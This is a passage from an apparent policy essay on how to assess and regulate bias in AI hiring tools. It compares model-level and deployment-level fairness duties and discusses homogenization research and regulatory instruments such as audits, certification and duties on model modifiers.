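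The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 that turned these principles into contract terms. Agencies must obtain basic documents, such as the developer's acceptable use policy and a summary of how it trained and evaluated the model. Users must have a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency can ask for more detail, including the results of bias evaluations, but should not insist on seeing the model's weights. If an agency terminates a contract because the developer fails to fix a violation, the developer pays for removing the model.

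An agency can apply these terms before it knows what it will use the model for. It needs prompts, answers and the developer's documents, but it doesn't need applicants, selection rates or a cutoff. The neutrality principle also concerns what the developer did intentionally, so it is closer to disparate treatment than to disparate impact.

Neutral answers are different from fair results between groups. Suppose one model gives a balanced answer about affirmative action and another argues for one side. If an employer used each to rank 1,000 résumés, either model could produce an impact ratio of 0.6 or 1.0. A model could therefore satisfy the order while its rankings excluded group B for reasons unrelated to the job, or violate it while ranking everyone fairly.

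The two aims can also conflict. The order objects to "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", citing as one example a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. A developer that trained an image generator to draw more women as engineers might violate the order. A correction that makes a model respond less to the race a name suggests, such as the one Karvonen and Marks tested, is much easier to defend, because the order also opposes discrimination by race or sex. It is less certain that a developer could defend choosing between two equally accurate versions of a model because one selected more Black applicants, especially since the Office of Legal Counsel treats changes made to alter racial balance as intentional discrimination.

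The order covers only what federal agencies buy, and it gives rejected applicants no right to sue. An agency that used a compliant model to screen job applicants would still have to count how many people from each group the model selected to find out whether the screen had a disparate impact.

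## Should fairness be assessed at the model, at the deployment, or at both?

Colorado ties a developer's duties to the uses that developer promotes, while the EU gives separate duties to the developer of a general model and to the maker of a hiring product built on it. Each approach depends on a view about where assessing fairness is useful. Bias tests on a model often fail to predict disparities in its use, which is a reason to assess each deployment instead. But one employer's test of its own deployment cannot show whether every other employer using the model rejects the same applicants.

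### The case for the deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most safety questions about a model have no answer until someone specifies where people will use it. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The email may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to click, and the harm comes from the linked web page, which the model never receives. A developer would have to stop its model from writing any emails to be sure that it never wrote a phishing email.

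The same reasoning applies to hiring. A model that scores one résumé from a pool of 1,000 doesn't receive the other 999, the employer's cutoff, or any record of how well past hires did the job. An employer with a fair screen could send it the same request as an employer whose screen excludes group B for no good reason, so the developer can't train the model to help the first and refuse the second.

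Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to bias. They don't analyze why, but one likely reason is that criminals hide the context on purpose, while most employers would describe the job honestly if asked. Developers can also recognize some faults with little context. Hardly any employer has a legitimate reason to want lower scores for applicants with Black-sounding names, so a developer can test for that before release. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some interventions work best at the model and others at the system or the deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

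Changing a model for every user can also spoil legitimate uses. Raman and colleagues give the example of old American property deeds, many of which contain clauses that barred people of certain races from owning or living in a house. California requires its counties to find and redact these clauses, but a model trained to avoid racially discriminatory language may be bad at finding it. This objection applies to removing information from a model but not to testing it, since a developer can measure how a model responds to names on résumés without changing how it reads deeds.

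The largest set of real hiring data also supports assessing fairness at each deployment. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play online games and recommended some of the applicants to the employer. Across all positions combined, it recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But 10.6% of the positions with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. This happened even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model.

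A regulator that wanted to concentrate on the riskiest deployments would need a way to identify them. Model size is a poor guide, because even a simple formula can discriminate severely if a hospital uses it to allocate organs. Raman and colleagues would judge risk by how severe the harm could be, whether people can avoid the system, how widely it operates, and which groups bear the harm. Assessing any of these requires knowing how the system is used.

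### The case for the model

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that an isolated arbitrary decision, such as a hiring manager interviewing only people with purple shoelaces, usually does not wrong the people it excludes. Employers have no general duty to choose criteria that serve their own interests well, and the next manager will use different ones. But when a single system replaces a thousand managers, the same arbitrary criteria apply to all their decisions, and a misjudgment can shut someone out of a whole field of work.

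Creel and Hellman think the wrong is this systematic exclusion, which needs a justification that an arbitrary rule cannot provide. They would therefore make decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness to the algorithm, rather than require every rule to be sensible.

Their argument is broader than disparate impact. A model could meet the standard definitions of group fairness and still reject the same individuals everywhere it is used. If those people had no protected characteristic in common, they would have no disparate impact claim, however many employers rejected them.

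Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization and propose a measure of it. If k employers consider the same applicants and employer i rejects a share rᵢ of them, then

H = Pr(all k employers reject the applicant) / (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ)

The denominator is the share of applicants who would be rejected by every employer if the employers' decisions were unrelated, so H = 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. Suppose three employers each reject 60% of the same 1,000 applicants, as the employer in the résumé example does. If their decisions were unrelated, 21.6% of applicants would get no interview. If all three used the same scores and cutoff, 60% would get none, and H would be about 2.8. Each employer's impact ratio could be 0.6 in both situations, so testing the deployments one at a time would not reveal the difference.

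A group version of the measure multiplies each group's rejection rates and then averages across groups. If all three employers reject 50% of group A and 70% of group B, the measure is only about 1.08. In experiments on three public data sets, Bommasani and colleagues likewise found that the effects on individuals were generally larger than those on racial groups. Training models on the same data reliably increased homogenization.

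In experiments with an image model, CLIP, and a language model, RoBERTa, building systems on the same foundation model had mixed effects on how homogeneous their results were, which surprised the researchers. Training only a simple classifier on the unchanged foundation model's output consistently produced more homogeneous results than fine-tuning the whole model. An employer that only writes a prompt also leaves the model unchanged, so its results may overlap more with other employers' than a fine-tuned model's would. However, the experiments did not test prompting.

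### Different models, similar mistakes

Employers might avoid the problem by using models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that this helps less than one would expect. The study compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

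Kim and colleagues then had 20 language models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each of 20 employers used a model chosen at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. The figure would be 0.3% with 20 unrelated rankings and 75% with one shared ranking. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job.

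The same doubt applies to the pymetrics data. Of the people who applied to four positions, pymetrics recommended 10% for none of them, and of those who applied to ten, 4%. On average it declined to recommend 41.8% of applications, so unrelated decisions would produce roughly 3% and 0.02%. (These are approximate, because some positions were stricter than others. A comparison that allowed for this still found more overlap than chance at every number of applications.)

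*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* contrasts this with an earlier study, in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that study overlapped no more than expected by chance. But the researchers made the résumés equally appealing apart from the characteristics they were studying, so there were few weak candidates for the companies to agree about. Real applicants differ in ability, and the pymetrics data contain no independent measure of it.

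*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found some evidence of the same problem in medicine. Several models tended to fail on the same images, and dermatologists' errors partly predicted which ones. The paper also found that improving individual models mostly did not reduce the overlap.

The pymetrics researchers could check how applicants would have fared elsewhere because the company could rerun its models. They put 939 applicants through 495 models, and each applicant passed at least 52. Because people do not apply for every job, the researchers also simulated applications only to related positions. An applicant then needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

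### Does a shared model exclude more people?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that sharing a model does not reduce the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten candidates will go without a job however the firms rank them. Under a shared ranking, the runner-up at one firm gets the job at the next.

They also doubt that a shared model is more likely to shut out a whole group. It would be more likely to do so if every available algorithm were extremely biased against some group. If none were, a shared model could not exclude a whole group, but several different models still could, because a person whom every firm ranks second may never be hired. A shared model might even make discrimination easier to find and correct, since the results depend on one ranking.

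The hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues supports part of this. They gave each of 30 firms one job to fill from 60 applicants. When all the firms used one language model, the applicants who were hired got jobs at firms they liked better, because the top candidates could choose among many offers. People who could send only a few applications were also at less of a disadvantage. Sending 30 applications instead of one made getting a job about twice as likely with a shared model, and about seven times as likely when firms' preferences were random. The firms did worse, however, because they hired fewer of the applicants whom human raters had scored highest.

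The fixed number of jobs is a convincing answer to the claim that a shared model must leave more people unemployed. It is a less convincing answer to the concern that the same people will stay unemployed over time. Hedden and Raghavan consider a single round of hiring, but someone near the bottom of a shared ranking this year will probably be near the bottom again next year. The argument also applies less well to loans, since a lender does not have to make a fixed number of them.

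Homogenization is a good reason to track a model's effects across many customers. It is a weaker reason to test the model alone before release, because rejections can overlap only once several employers use it. A vendor with many clients could track these effects across customers, as could a developer or regulator with access to the clients' records, but a single employer could not.

### Required processes instead of required outcomes

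Raman and colleagues propose duties for both the model and its deployment. They think lawmakers cannot sensibly require particular outcomes from a general-purpose model, such as selection rates within 80% of each other, before its context is known. Raman and colleagues would instead require companies to follow procedures that produce the information needed to act once the context is known.

Their duties for "providers" cover anyone who makes a general-purpose model available to others, including developers and hosting sites such as Hugging Face. A provider would have to study how its design choices affect fairness later, including which biases survive pretraining and fine-tuning, how fine-tuning can reduce them, and whether its safeguards withstand attempts to break them. If it lacked the money for this research, it would have to disclose enough for outsiders to do it. It would also have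 to fix obvious problems, such as training data in which every picture of some group is offensive.

A provider would also disclose whom it supplies and in which fields. Otherwise, when a hiring screen turns out to be biased, the developer and the employer can each blame the other. The disclosures would help auditors find where one model influences many decisions about the same people. To protect business secrets, the information could go to a regulator or certification body instead of the public.

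Deployers would disclose their users' social groups, what the system remembers about users, how it personalizes its answers, what the deployers use the model for, and any changes they have made to it. This list suits chatbots better than hiring. In the résumé example, the user is a recruiter and the people at risk are applicants who never use the system, so a hiring version would have to cover the applicants' social groups instead.

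Deployers would also have to evaluate the system in its context. Raman and colleagues sort evaluations into eight types, based on whether they take place before or after deployment, whether the data are natural or synthetic, and whether insiders or outsiders run them. The last column below applies each type to the résumé screen.

| Evaluation | Stage | Data | Evaluator | For the résumé screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
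| Benchmarks | Before | Synthetic | Internal | The developer swaps names on invented résumés |
| Bug bounty | Before | Synthetic | External | Outsiders earn rewards for finding prompts that produce biased scores |
| Historical data | Before | Natural | Internal | The employer scores last year's applicants |
| Compliance audit | Before | Natural | External | An auditor checks the selection rates among those applicants |
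| Simulations | After | Synthetic | Internal | The employer sends invented applicants through the live screen |
| Public red teaming | After | Synthetic | External | Members of the public try to make the live screen discriminate |
| A/B testing | After | Natural | Internal | The employer tries two prompts on randomly divided applicants |
| Incident reporting | After | Natural | External | Rejected applicants report suspicious results |

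For a disparate impact case, the most useful evidence comes from historical data, compliance audits and A/B tests, because they can produce selection rates for real applicants. Incident reports reveal conspicuous failures, but a person who receives one rejection can't tell that the ratio between two groups' selection rates is 0.6. Tests with invented applicants are better for finding which résumé detail changed the score. Some tests also require insider access. OpenAI, for example, studied how its chatbot responded to users of different backgrounds, using conversations that outside researchers could not have obtained.

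Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal carries risks. Collecting group labels can expose noncitizens and gay or transgender people to surveillance. Heavy paperwork could drive out small companies and strengthen the largest ones, so Raman and colleagues would scale duties to a company's resources and the potential harm. They don't ask developers to publish pretraining data, partly because researchers do not yet know how to interpret it for this purpose. They also say that sharing duties with deployers should not excuse developers for harm that comes from their models.

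Anthis and colleagues put more weight on what developers should share with researchers, namely information about actual usage and about how their models respond to real users' prompts. For hiring, this would show how recruiters phrase their requests, which would make model-level tests more realistic. Because there are far too many uses to test by hand, Anthis and colleagues also suggest using AI to simulate users and grade the answers, though they warn that the grading model will have biases of its own.

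### Restrictions, certificates and audits

A developer's contracts could forbid résumé ranking, or allow it only if the employer measures selection rates and a person reviews each rejection. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that detecting misuse afterward is easier than training a model to refuse, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account together. For example, an account that submits 1,000 résumés in an afternoon and asks for scores is fairly easy to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Requiring human review may not be enough, because studies cited by Raman and colleagues found that human oversight often fails to prevent bias. Applicants usually could not enforce any of these terms, because they are not parties to the contract.

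Certification could work for a named use, such as ranking customer service applicants with one model version and one prompt. In aviation, a company that makes a major change to a certified aircraft design needs a new approval for the change. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) includes aviation among its case studies. A certificate for a résumé screen would similarly have to lapse when the vendor changed the prompt or the developer replaced the model.

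New York City has tried something close to certification with Local Law 144, which requires employers to get an independent bias audit before they use certain automated hiring tools. Many employers have avoided the audit by deciding for themselves that the law does not cover them. The city's guidance also appears to let a vendor pool data from many employers, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. Pymetrics would have reported a comfortable 0.90 for Black applicants using pooled data, and an employer with one of the affected positions would have had no warning.

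Colorado has adopted, in part, duties triggered by advertising. Such duties could go further and require a developer to test its claims, but they still wouldn't cover a developer that sells to recruiters without mentioning hiring.

A duty to act once notified of a problem would fill some of that gap. Suppose an employer tells a developer that its model, with a common type of prompt, produced a ratio of 0.6 among 1,000 applicants. The developer would then have to investigate within a fixed time, warn customers with similar uses, and either correct the problem or explain why it could not. This duty would cover uses the developer never promoted or foresaw. But it would begin only after people have been harmed and someone has measured the outcomes. Employers may also hesitate to send a developer evidence that a plaintiff could later obtain.

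Independent researchers could do more of the counting if they had access to companies' data. The pymetrics study was possible because the company supplied its data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research. The researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they ask legislators to consider making access compulsory, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. Developers' incentives are another reason for outside testing. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a developer may prefer not to look for dangers, because if it finds one it cannot fix, it must admit to releasing the model knowingly.

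Finally, a law could put duties on companies that modify models. Williams and colleagues consider regulating these companies directly, requiring the original developer to limit risky modifications, or relying on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law. They recommend guidance now, some requirements for original developers, and targeted duties for modifiers if those measures aren't enough. Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models when they wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of others, so a rule for every modifier would reach a huge number of small companies.

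Williams and colleagues write about dangers such as cyberattacks, so their ideas need some adjustment to apply to fairness. One possible criterion they mention is how much computing power a company used to modify a model. That would be a bad test for hiring, because fine-tuning on a few thousand past hires takes little computing power and can teach a model an employer's old preferences. A rule that applied to anyone who adapts a model for decisions about people would fit better. Williams and colleagues also leave out companies that use a model as it is, though such a company can create a disparity just by setting a cutoff.

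### How the proposals compare

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a hard case for several of these instruments because the developer loses sight of them.

| Instrument | Who has the information? | Who can change the outcome? | Cost to small deployers | Does it work for open-weight models? | Remedy for an injured person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required processes (Raman and colleagues) | Developers on design and customers; deployers on use and results | Both | Moderate, less if duties scale with size | Partly, because no developer can list every user | None directly |
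| Use restrictions | The developer, from account activity | The developer, by closing accounts | Low, unless the employer loses its tool | Hardly | None |
| Certification for a named use | The certifier and the seller | The seller | Low if the seller pays | Yes, for a fixed copy and prompt | None directly |
| Duties triggered by advertising | The advertiser | The advertiser, for its product | Low | Yes, if someone advertises the use | Possible, if applicants can sue over false or untested claims |
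| Duties triggered by notice | Whoever counted, then the developer | The developer for the model; the employer for the prompt and cutoff | Low | The developer can warn users but cannot recall copies | Possible, if ignoring notice creates liability |
| Audit access | Employers and vendors | Nobody, until someone acts on the audit | Staff time to supply records | Good for testing the model, poor for finding its users | None, but it supplies evidence |
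| Duties on modifiers | The modifier, though it may know little about the original model | The modifier | High for those that fine-tune | Yes | Possible, if the duty includes liability |

The information problem gets worse as more companies come between the developer and the employer. Hopkins and colleagues show that explanations of a model's predictions become less accurate when each company has to build its explanation on those of its suppliers. A small employer at the end of the chain may receive a wrong explanation of its own screen.

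Doing some of the work once can also cost much less. If 500 small employers each paid $5,000 to test the same product for the same kind of job, they would spend $2.5 million in total. A single $250,000 study by the vendor would come to $500 per employer. The employers would still need to calculate their own selection rates, but that requires little more than a spreadsheet and records of applicants' groups.

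Duties on modifiers and deployers matter more for open-weight models, because the developer can't monitor accounts or withdraw a bad version. Those who modify or deploy these models are also in some ways better placed to meet such duties. Williams and colleagues note that a company with access to a model's weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of its changes than one that works through a developer's interface.

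These comparisons suggest that fairness should be assessed at both the model and the deployment. Developers can study design choices and, for models they host, look for patterns across customers. But showing that an employer's screen has a disparate impact requires records from the deployment.

### Does disclosure without liability change anything?

Every instrument is weakest in the last column of the table. A company could study its model, publish a ratio of 0.6, and go on selling the product. Raman and colleagues concede that transparency may not prevent harm without some means of redress, and that market pressure is not enough. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of harmful uses, but see no legal tool to enforce it. In an essay abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Banks et al. on Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, 2026), four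 law professors call current doctrine poorly equipped for the ways AI may reinforce group inequality.

One reply is that publicity sometimes works by itself. Raman and colleagues cite a handful of cases, including audits of predictive policing systems that led to a public outcry and the systems' suspension. I don't expect publicity to help much in hiring.

Market pressure comes from customers, and the customer here is the employer. A rejected applicant did not choose the model and often doesn't know which one scored her.

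Employers are already liable for disparate impact, but many claims fail for lack of evidence. The applicants suing Workday, for example, could not get the company to hand over its customers' applicant data. If the law required a record of which employers used which model, version and prompt, a plaintiff would at least know whom to sue and what to ask for. Disclosure of this kind would make existing liability easier to enforce without creating any new liability.

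Without a duty to investigate, holding developers liable only for disparities they know about discourages testing. Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) presents an article by Edwin Eboigbe that distinguishes discriminatory rules in code, patterns learned from skewed data, and untested design choices. Eboigbe connects the last of these to a duty to investigate, which he calls underdeveloped.

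Such a duty could give some legal force to the procedures that Raman and colleagues propose, without requiring equal outcomes. A developer could be liable for never checking how a change in post-training affected common uses. The plaintiff's case would still be difficult to prove, because she would have to show that a reasonable test would have found the disparity and that the developer or the employer could then have reduced it.
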